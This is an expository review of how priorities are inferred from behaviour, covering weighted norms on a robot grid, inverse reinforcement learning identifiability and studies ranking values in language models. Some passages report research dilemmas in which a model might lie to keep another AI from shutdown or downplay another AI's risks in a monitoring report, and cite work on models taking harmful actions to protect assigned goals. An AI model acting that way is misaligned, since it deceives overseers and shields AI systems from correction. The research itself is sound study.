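### A robot on a three-by-three grid

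Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a grid of nine cells. The robot starts in the bottom-left cell. The cell above it is "bad", and the top-left cell is "good". One norm requires the robot always to be in the good cell, and the other forbids it from ever being in the bad cell. Each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the robot in one of the other three directions. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

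The robot's behaviour depends on the ratio of the two weights and falls into four regimes. Kasenberg and Scheutz took one pair of weights from each regime and used their planning method to generate ten episodes of ten time steps. They then gave the learner the two real norms and two distractors, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell".

| Bad-cell weight divided by good-cell weight | Behaviour | True weights (good, bad) | Recovered weights (good, bad, distractors) |
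|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | Goes straight up through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
| Above 14 | Ignores the good cell and avoids the bad one | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

Rough arithmetic explains where the boundaries lie. The route through the centre takes four moves instead of two, so the robot spends two extra time steps outside the good cell to avoid about one in the bad cell. That puts the first boundary near 2. The last boundary depends on the risk of slipping. A robot that tries to stay in the good cell slips into the bad one about once in 15 time steps and sometimes fails to get out at the first attempt, so it spends about one time step in the bad cell for every 14 in the good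 cell. If the bad-cell norm weighs more than 14 times as much as the good-cell norm, being in the good cell isn't worth the risk.

The recovered weights fall in the correct regime in all four cases. In the first three, they also reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly, even in a corner where the learner never saw the first demonstrator act. In the fourth, the policy is wrong in some cells, which Kasenberg and Scheutz think may be due to their choice of β.

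The recovered weights are less accurate. In the first case the true weights are equal, but the recovered weights make the good-cell norm twice as important. The robot's behaviour can't be used to correct this, because it goes straight through the bad cell whenever the bad-cell norm weighs less than 1.82 times as much as the good-cell norm, so either norm could be the weightier one. A priority ordering read off the recovered weights would therefore be an accident of the fitting procedure.

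In the other three regimes, the bad-cell norm always weighs more, but the robot behaves differently in each, so the order of the norms is not enough to predict what it will do. A robot that strictly ranked the bad-cell norm first would stay away from the good cell, as in the fourth regime, because it would accept any delay to reduce its time in the bad cell. The robot's behaviour in the second and third regimes matches neither strict ordering.

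Kasenberg and Scheutz say that more varied demonstrations lead to more accurate weights. If the robot behaves identically throughout a regime, more episodes on the same grid can't narrow the range of possible ratios, but a different grid might, because its boundaries are different. For example, on a grid where the robot must choose between one time step in the bad cell and one extra time step outside the good cell, the boundary is at 1, so the robot's choice would show which norm weighs more. A learner who could build such grids could start from the range 1.82 to 9.5, halve it with each grid, and know the ratio to within about 0.12 after six. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a similar method, in which a learner poses new moral dilemmas to the agent.

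The method is too slow for real robots, as its authors acknowledge. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

### Telling weights from strict priority

If each rule is either kept or broken, weights such as 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce strict priority, because each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, uses powers of two in this way to score how badly a car has violated a rulebook. A car that breaks the rules on collisions (weight 8) and clearance on the right (weight 1) gets an error value of 9. A car that broke only three rules below the collision rule (weights 4, 2 and 1) would get 7.

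This stops working when violations have a duration, as it does with lateness counted in minutes. Without discounting, 201 time steps of damage to the cleaning robot, at a weight of 200 each, would outweigh one time step of injury to a human, at a weight of 40,000. In the paper that introduced that robot, Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe a mixture of the two models, with strict priority between classes of norms and weights within each class.

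Suppose instead that violations are yes-or-no and the delivery robot has a weight of 3 for pavement, 2 for punctuality and 2 for quiet:

- **Pavement against punctuality.** Leaving the pavement costs 3 and being late costs 2, so the robot stays on the pavement.
- **Pavement against quiet.** The costs are again 3 and 2, so it stays on the pavement.
- **Punctuality against quiet.** Both cost 2, so it has no preference.
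- **Pavement against punctuality and quiet together.** Leaving the pavement costs 3, and being late and noisy costs 4, so it takes the road.

A strict robot that ranks the pavement rule first would stay on the pavement in the last conflict. In the two remaining conflicts, where either punctuality or quiet conflicts with the other two rules, both robots would stay on the pavement. So only one of the six possible conflicts among these rules can distinguish the two robots.

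A weighted robot departs from strict priority only if two or more opposing rules together outweigh the highest rule at stake. Conflicts between single rules therefore fit both models, however many an observer sees.

Even when several rules conflict, the weighted robot and the strict robot usually act the same way. Five yes-or-no rules can conflict in 90 ways, counting every way of putting some rules on one side and some on the other. The delivery robot with weights of 1,000, 50, 20, 12 and 10 acts differently from the strict robot in only one of them, when the pavement rule conflicts with the punctuality and quiet rules together. That conflict arose on Wednesday's crowded street, so an observer who missed it would have no evidence of the difference.

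Someone who can choose the conflicts needs only four of them to show that a robot follows strict priority among five yes-or-no rules:

1. Injury against the other four rules.
2. Land against pavement, punctuality and quiet.
3. Pavement against punctuality and quiet.
4. Punctuality against quiet.

If the robot protects the single rule in all four conflicts, every weight must exceed the sum of those below it, so strict priority correctly predicts all 90 outcomes. These conflicts also reveal the order, so a teacher can show both the order and that priority is strict with n − 1 conflicts, the same number needed to show the order alone. However, the first conflict would be unsuitable to stage on a real street.

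If the robot breaks a higher rule to keep several lower ones in any of these conflicts, the observer learns that the lower rules together outweigh the higher one, but not by how much. For example, weights of 5, 4 and 4 lead to the same choices as 3, 2 and 2 in all six conflicts. Conflicts with repeated violations could distinguish the two sets. Leaving the pavement twice and being noisy three times both total 6 under weights of 3, 2 and 2, but under 5, 4 and 4 they total 10 and 12, so leaving the pavement is the lesser violation.

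A learner that assumes strict priority would infer a contradiction from the 3, 2, 2 robot's choices, namely that pavement outranks each of punctuality and quiet but at least one of them outranks pavement. A strict robot that made an occasional mistake could leave the same record, as could one whose priorities depend on the circumstances. Repeating the conflict among all three would help to rule out random mistakes, because a weighted robot takes the road every time. Allowing for weights needn't require many more random examples, since weighted constraints have the same VC dimension as strict rankings.

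### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner is given the norms and has to find only a few weights. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner may have to find a separate reward for every state, or for every action in every state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the set of all rewards that would make an observed policy optimal, and note that it is large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good.

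If the reward depends only on the state, no other move can lead, on average, to more valuable states than the observed move does. Every reward that meets this condition in every state fits the behaviour equally well. In the simple case of the grid, the only unknown is the ratio of two weights, and each of the four regimes is a range of ratios that fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell choose among the rewards that fit by favouring one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the method, not from the agent's behaviour.

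An agent that sometimes makes worse moves reveals more, as in the models of noisy choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that gives every move some probability and favours better moves by a known amount. Even if the observer knows all these probabilities exactly, many rewards fit. For any values v that we assign to the states, there is exactly one reward that explains the behaviour:

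f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a leads to).

Here f(s, a) is the reward for making move a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent makes that move, and λ measures how random its choices are. A grid with nine cells and four moves in each cell has 36 rewards to find. The observed probabilities give only 27 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell add up to one. That leaves nine unknowns, one for each cell.

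An observer can't always tell whether an agent makes a move because the move itself is rewarding or because of what it can do afterwards. Suppose we change the delivery robot's rewards so that it gains 9 points for entering a private yard and loses 10 for leaving it a time step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 9 points at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If we also charge the robot 1 point for every further step it stays in the yard, the changes cancel out for every plan, so the robot behaves as before. But an observer who recovered these rewards would conclude that the robot likes trespassing.

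Skalse and colleagues describe other changes in reward that leave behaviour the same. If a reward can depend on what happens after a move, only its average affects behaviour. Suppose one road crossing in ten ends in a near miss. A penalty of 10 for each near miss then averages the same as a penalty of 1 for each crossing, so an observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour which one it has. If traffic increases and half of all crossings end in a near miss, the near-miss penalty rises to an average of 5 per crossing, while the crossing penalty stays at 1.

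The behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent leaves more possible rewards open than almost any other source of data that Skalse and colleagues compare. Its behaviour shows which moves are best but not by how much, and it may never visit some states. Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour are much more informative if the person making them errs more often when the options are close in value. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every step possible in the environment, but only if the errors follow the assumed pattern exactly.

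Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known norms removes most of these possibilities, since the private yard can't have its own bonus if no norm mentions it, but some can remain. On Kasenberg and Scheutz's grid, every time step breaks either "always be in the good cell" or "never be in the good cell", so adding the same amount to both weights adds the same penalty to every journey. The same is true of the two norms about the bad cell. Weights of 0.3 for each real norm and 0.2 for each distractor make the same behaviour optimal as 0.5 for each real norm and 0 for each distractor.

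The fixed β is probably why the recovered weights for the distractors were close to zero. If opposite norms both have weight, moves differ less in cost, and the model's choices become more random than the demonstrator's. An observer who found a weight of zero might conclude that the robot doesn't hold the norm, but the robot's behaviour showed only how that norm compares with its opposite.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

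Observing the agent in a second environment helps separate the reward for a move from the value of where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to recover the reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The agent must have the same reward in both, and the effects of its moves must differ sufficiently between them. On a nine-cell grid with four moves, comparing the two policies gives 36 equations for 18 unknown values, one for each cell in each environment. If the two environments are identical, the second set of demonstrations adds no information.

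Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the theorem but may not help in practice, because the equations then magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities into large errors in the reward. Data from two environments can still mislead a learner, as happened with the two experts whose shared reward came out as its exact negative. The theorem also requires every move to have a positive probability, which rules out a robot that never errs, just as such a robot had no finite Bradley–Terry scores.

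The same theorem also holds for identical environments if the agents' discount factors differ enough. The formula for f shows why this helps. With a discount factor of zero, the term for future states disappears, and the difference in reward between two moves is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The earlier settings, which treated each choice as complete in itself, in effect used a discount factor of zero.

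*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, which the learner may not know. If the learner assumes the wrong factors, the set of rewards that fits the behaviour may exclude the true one. An observer who misjudged how far ahead a robot plans could similarly mistake a short planning horizon for a low priority on safety. In experiments with many different experts, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit the behaviour, so the learner could narrow down both the factors and the reward.

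A known deadline can also provide the missing information in a single environment. As the end of its shift approaches, a robot has less future to plan for, so its behaviour depends more on immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that observing this change can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the robot can reach every state in sufficiently varied ways. If moves on the three-by-three grid never failed, five time steps before the deadline would be enough, because every cell is at most four moves from the start and the robot can use up spare time by driving into a wall.

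When rules are yes-or-no and strictly ranked, a new environment helps when it brings new pairs of rules into conflict. For weighted rules, even an environment with the same conflicts can help if it changes how long the violations last or how likely they are. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so adding environments may be more useful than adding new kinds of data.

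### Learning priorities since 2018

*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) proposes learning the norms and their weights together. An earlier algorithm by Kasenberg already looked for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than a randomly moving agent would. But it produced a list of alternatives from which only one norm was to be chosen, so it couldn't represent an agent with several conflicting norms.

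Hüyük and colleagues return to strict priority. Their method learns both the objectives and their order from an expert's choices between pairs of outcomes. It allows for errors and treats small differences as ties.

They first tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, where the first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold and the second was to shrink the tumour. After 1,000 comparisons, it predicted 92.4 per cent of new preferences correctly, while a method that learned a single reward from the same comparisons predicted 89.1 per cent. The error bar on the first figure is 2.7 points, so the advantage is modest. A method that learned from the clinicians' simulated behaviour, half of which was random, predicted 88.1 per cent.

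If a model with two ordered objectives fits better, that doesn't prove that the agent uses strict priority. The model includes the single reward as a special case, and it still did best, though by a smaller margin, when a single reward had generated the preferences.

The second test used about 2.45 million comparisons from decisions about which American patients received donated livers in 2019. The two objectives were need, measured by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, measured by how many days the transplant would add. Under the single-reward method, one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however much the patients' needs differed. Under the ordered model, the exchange rate was similar and steady when needs differed by less than 60 days, but above 65 days almost no amount of benefit could make up for the difference.

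If one patient's need is greater by 70 days, the single-reward model predicts that a benefit about 112 days greater for the other patient would reverse the decision, while the ordered model predicts that it wouldn't. As with the robot, the two models differ only in conflicts where a lower priority strongly favours the other option. The ordered model's prediction fits American practice, in which hospitals receive offers for their sickest patients first and clinicians then decide whether to accept.

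More recent work on driving often takes the priorities as given. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, covers rulebooks among other methods, and *ScenicRules* assigns its power-of-two weights from a rulebook people have already written.

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) instead learn the weights from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations. Their logic attaches weights to the parts of a formula, and learning them directly leads to constraints in which unknown weights are multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. After this change and a step that prunes unnecessary parts of the problem, a standard optimisation method can find the best weights while keeping safety guarantees. They tested the method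 on robot navigation and on real Formula 1 data. Many other sets of weights may still fit equally well, as on the three-by-three grid, and a user who wanted to know the agent's priorities would need to know those too.

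## Value priorities measured in language models

A language model that must choose between telling the truth and protecting a patient faces the same kind of conflict as the delivery robot, but nobody has given it a ranked list of rules. Its priorities come from training on text, feedback and written principles, and even its developers may not know what they are. Researchers try to infer these priorities by writing dilemmas, recording what the model chooses and ranking the values behind its choices. They treat each value like a rule that each option supports or goes against.

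### From dilemmas to a ranking

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity. The values come from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers started with 1,040 short questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas and labelled the values behind each action. The researchers then drew 3,000 of these dilemmas at random.

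In one dilemma, the model is monitoring another AI that may be developing harmful capabilities but also provides healthcare to vulnerable people. The model can downplay the risks in its report, which supports care and protection, or report them accurately, which supports protection, professionalism and truthfulness. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other. Chiu and colleagues use these wins to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as chess federations do for players. Elo ratings use the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

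All the leading models tested ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, but GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh.

A fitted ranking needs testing on choices that were not used to fit it. The closest test by Chiu and colleagues compares their ratings with results on HarmBench, which measures whether models comply with malicious requests. Across 28 models, higher ratings for privacy were associated with greater safety (a rank correlation of 0.51) and higher ratings for care with less safety (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had correlations significant at the 5 per cent level, when about one would be expected by chance. The ratings are therefore related to how models differ in other settings, but they may still be poor at predicting how one model will resolve a new conflict.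 Researchers could test this by fitting the ratings to 2,500 of the dilemmas and predicting the choices in the other 500.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, use a much longer list of 3,307 values, which earlier researchers had found Claude models expressing in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and generated over 410,000 scenarios, fewer than three per pair. The full list forms about 5.5 million pairs, so if the values had a true total ordering, the sample would include only about 91 of its 3,306 adjacent pairs.

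In one study, researchers looked for scenarios in which 12 language models disagree, because disagreement may reveal gaps in the written specifications that developers use in training. They weren't trying to find a priority ordering. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement. For those with the most disagreement, the researchers also counted how often each model expressed values from 26 broad categories. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than other models did, and OpenAI models expressed efficiency more often. These counts compare models with one another, so they don't show that a Claude model ranks ethical responsibility above efficiency.

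The five OpenAI models that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues studied share a published specification, yet they disagreed sharply in over 26,000 scenarios. The researchers trace some of these disagreements to conflicts between principles, such as assuming that the user has good intentions and withholding dangerous information. When a specification doesn't rank two conflicting principles, models can rank them differently, so an observer who worked out one model's priorities would learn little about the specification's.

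*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with opposed values on opposite sides. The study tests only opposed pairs, 12 of the 45 possible. Each pair has three scenarios, and GPT-4o wrote five versions of each scenario for every condition.

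The 12 pairs fall into two groups. One sets power and achievement against universalism and benevolence. The other sets self-direction, stimulation and hedonism against security, conformity and tradition. No value in one group is paired with a value in the other, just as the courier's street rules never conflicted with the warehouse rules. Even if the order within each group were known, there would be 10!/(4!6!) = 210 ways to combine the two orders.

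Zhang, Xiao and colleagues can still publish complete rankings because they rank values by average score rather than by wins. GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 6 on how well it fits a value. In GPT-5.2's ranking, for example, universalism is second and self-direction fourth, although no scenario made the model choose between them. The order of these two values depends on whether the judge's scores mean the same thing for both. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but this doesn't show whether a 5 for universalism indicates a better fit than a 4 for self-direction.

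*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests every pair of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,302 dilemmas that each become more serious over five steps. *RobotValues* (2026) shows images of household situations to models that might control robots and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the actions they choose.

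| Study | Values | Pairs covered | Material | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | 16 | Not fixed in advance (120 possible) | 3,000 dilemmas, 25 per pair if evenly spread | Elo ratings |
| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | 3,307 | 150,000 of 5.5 million | Over 410,000 scenarios, fewer than 3 per pair | No ranking; counts in 26 categories |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | 10 | 12 of 45 | 3 scenarios per pair, in 5 versions | Average scores from a judge |
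| Wasson and colleagues | 7 | All 21 | 6 comparisons per pair, each in two orders | Choice probabilities |
| Wu and colleagues | 6, or 10 in a second analysis | Not fixed in advance (15 or 45 possible) | 3,302 dilemmas of 5 steps | Share of appearances in which the model chose the value |

### What 3,000 dilemmas can settle

Sixteen values can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. If a language model followed one of these orderings without error, the merge insertion sorting algorithm could find it using at most 46 chosen conflicts between two values. With conflicts drawn at random, it would take about 398 on average (120 × H(15), where H(15) is the 15th harmonic number). The 3,000 dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues use are more than enough by that standard.

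The dilemmas differ in their details, so a model may favour privacy over care in one and the reverse in another. Assume for simplicity that each dilemma involves exactly two values and that all 120 pairs appear equally often, which gives 25 dilemmas per pair. If we judged each of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ordering only by its own 25 dilemmas, we would need every value to beat the next one down in about 75 per cent of their conflicts to be 95 per cent confident of the whole ordering.

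Elo ratings do better because they also use each value's record against the other 14. For n values of similar strength and k dilemmas per pair, the variance of the difference between two log scores is about

8/(nk) = 8/(16 × 25) = 0.02.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 0.14, or 25 Elo points. To rank two particular values with 95 per cent confidence, we would need a difference of about 48 points, which means the higher-ranked value wins 57 per cent of their conflicts.

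Getting all 16 values in the right order is much harder. Suppose their true ratings are evenly spaced and the top value would beat the bottom one in 91 per cent of conflicts. Neighbours are then only 27 points apart, and each neighbouring pair has about a one-in-six chance of being ranked in the wrong order. We should expect two or three such mistakes among the 15 pairs. Reducing the chance of even one mistake to 5 per cent would take more than 20,000 dilemmas.

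Under the same assumptions, two values three places apart would nearly always be ranked in the right order, and the top value would nearly always be ranked first or second. The data can therefore support the claims that privacy is near the top, that creativity, adaptability and learning are near the bottom, and that DeepSeek V3 ranks care much higher than GPT-4.1 does. They probably can't show whether care is tenth or eleventh for a given model.

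This calculation rests on assumptions that favor the study. The 3,000 dilemmas come from about 1,000 of the original questions, about three from each. If dilemmas from the same question always received the same answer, the errors would be about 1.7 times as large. The researchers also sampled dilemmas rather than pairs of values, so some pairs may have far fewer than 25 dilemmas.

If truthfulness leads a model to report the dangerous AI accurately, the method also credits professionalism with a win. A value that often appears alongside truthfulness could therefore earn a high rating without ever affecting a model's choice. More dilemmas of the same kind would make that rating look more certain without correcting it. *RobotValues* assigns credit in much the same way. To separate truthfulness from professionalism, researchers need dilemmas in which the two favour different actions.

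Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same dilemmas. If the reasons for breaching privacy happened to be weak in the 3,000 dilemmas, every model that weighed those reasons well would rank privacy high.

### Wording and stated values

A firm priority shouldn't depend on which option comes first. Wasson and colleagues tested this by showing five models two short descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and asking which was morally worse. They recorded the probability each model gave to answering "1" or "2" instead of collecting repeated answers. They ran the test at six levels of severity, then swapped the order of the descriptions and asked again.

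Testing five models at six levels gave 30 cases. In 26 of them, swapping the descriptions changed the ranking of the principles or the way the answers failed to form a ranking. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results stayed the same at only three of the six levels.

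In their instructions, Chiu and colleagues always label taking a proposed action "Action 1" and not taking it "Action 2". A model that tends to pick the first option, or to avoid acting, would therefore raise the ratings of the values that usually go with that answer.

Rankings can also be stable. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits one Bradley–Terry scale to a model's aversion to losing various goals and another to its judgments of how severe various harms are. Reversing the order of the options, or leaving out any one prompt template, barely changed either ranking (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). Reversing the options is the stronger test, since leaving out one template still keeps most of the data. The result is compatible with that of Wasson and colleagues because its scores are fitted to many comparisons at once,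 while each of Wasson and colleagues' rankings rests on a single set of 21 probabilities.

Asking a model what it values gives a different answer from watching it choose. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value in each pair mattered more, using five wordings of the question. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked, but first in their choices. The correlations between the stated and revealed rankings were −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings appear unrelated to the revealed ones rather than reversed.

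Chiu and colleagues conclude that a model's choices are a more reliable guide to its priorities than its stated rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the rankings revealed by Claude's choices agreed at 0.762 across five contexts, such as healthcare and education, while its stated rankings agreed at 0.550 across the five wordings. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.692 and 0.629. But the first figure for each model measures agreement across contexts, while the second measures agreement across wordings. The contexts also averaged hundreds of dilemmas each, enough for many quirks of wording to cancel out.

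### Cycles and changing priorities

If a model prioritizes value A over B, B over C, and C over A, no ordering fits all its answers. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, allow for such cycles by representing priorities as a graph, with an arrow from the preferred value or instruction to the other. The arrows can change with the context.

Wasson and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had 60 sets of answers, one for each model, level of severity and order of presentation, and each set covered all 21 pairs. They asked three questions of each set:

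- **Does one ranking predict the more likely answer for every pair?** It did in 36 of the 60 sets.
- **Does the model give those answers with a probability of at least 90 per cent?** It did in eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- **Could the probabilities come from a model that picks one of several fixed rankings at random each time?** They could in 13 sets.

A model can pass the first test and fail the third. Suppose it always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time. The ranking A, B, C predicts the more likely answer whenever there is one. But if the model were drawing from several rankings, every ranking it drew would have to put A above B and B above C, so it would always judge A worse than C.

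The 36 successes show that the models' answers have some structure. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, only about one in 400 possible results (5,040 of 2,097,152) would form a ranking. The structure is still weaker than a firm ordering and often changes when the options swap places. The study used models without extended reasoning and recorded the first word of each answer, so deliberation might make the answers more consistent. Chiu and colleagues found that more reasoning made little difference to the overall rankings, but they didn't test for cycles.

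Wu and colleagues found a fairly stable order across the five steps of their dilemmas. Most of the nine models put care first, followed by fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty and loyalty. The preferences changed in strength as the stakes rose. When fairness was an option, Gemini chose it about 53 per cent of the time at the first step and 68 per cent at the last. Wu and colleagues state that every model kept the direction of each preference throughout, but they also report that Claude moved from slightly favouring sanctity to slightly avoiding it. The models could see their earlier choices, which may have made them more consistent.

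Priorities changed more when Zhang, Xiao and colleagues altered the situation. All ten models they tested gave tradition a higher relative priority in concrete conflicts than in an abstract questionnaire. When the prompt demanded an immediate and binding choice, nine of the ten lowered tradition's priority, and all ten raised that of security.

Roles had an even stronger effect. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the model's responses fitted the value best when it argued for the value, less well when it decided neutrally and worst when it argued against the value. When told to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max put the chosen value first every time, even hedonism, which had ranked tenth for one model and ninth for the other.

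The supreme-principle result is weak evidence against a default ordering, because a model can play a hedonist without being one by default. The result matters more for prediction, because companies often give a model a role when they build it into a product, and a ranking measured without that role may not describe what the product will do. Self-direction and universalism were harder to shift. None of the ten models evaluated either value negatively on average, even when the prompt invited criticism of it.

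A model can have good reason to change its priorities when circumstances change, but not when the same two options are just listed in a different order.

### What an average ranking hides

A single ranking is still useful for some purposes because it is short enough to compare across dozens of models, and its top and bottom items can stay near the ends even when the middle items change order. Violations of physical care ranked worst or second worst in 28 of Wasson and colleagues' 36 successful sets. A full conditional ordering would need far more data, even from a model that made no errors.

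But an average can produce an ordering that the model never follows. Suppose a model has two sets of priorities:

- In hospital dilemmas, which make up 60 per cent of the data, it ranks privacy first, then truthfulness, then care.
- In school dilemmas, the other 40 per cent, it ranks truthfulness first, then care, then privacy.

If every pair appears equally often in each setting, truthfulness beats privacy 40 per cent of the time and care 100 per cent of the time, for an average of 70 per cent. Privacy beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and care averages 20 per cent. Ranking the values by these averages gives truthfulness, privacy, care, which is wrong for both settings. It puts truthfulness above privacy, although privacy wins most of the conflicts between the two.

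*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that if preferences depend on a context the learner can't see, and pairs are drawn uniformly, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their average chance of winning. If two contexts have different orderings, more data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal that there are two.

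Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, one for each combination of severity level and presentation order. On these averages, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the several-rankings test, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the several-rankings test on its averages but failed it on all 12 separate sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

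Wasson and colleagues call the averaged hierarchy an artefact. Averaging does make the several-rankings test easier to pass, because it pulls conflicting probabilities towards 50 per cent, and a model that gave 50 per cent for every pair would pass. The lack of an exact match between the average and any of the 12 rankings is weaker evidence for their claim. Seven principles have 5,040 possible orders, so a model with one underlying order and small wording effects could also produce 12 rankings that all differ slightly from the average. Near-complete reversals like Grok's are harder to explain that way.

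The agreement on first and last place may also be due simply to the severity of the examples. Human raters had judged the examples of physical harm to be more severe than those of disloyalty at every level. A model might put physical care first only because a broken leg is worse than a missed family party, and might rank the two principles differently if the disloyalty were treason.

Researchers can check for hidden contexts by fitting separate rankings, if they know which contexts to separate. Chiu and colleagues fitted one ranking for actions that affect humans and another for actions that affect other AI systems. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher for humans, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher for AI systems. The two rankings were more alike in more capable models. For less capable models, a single ranking of the 16 values would be a poor guide to how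 they treat either humans or other AI systems.
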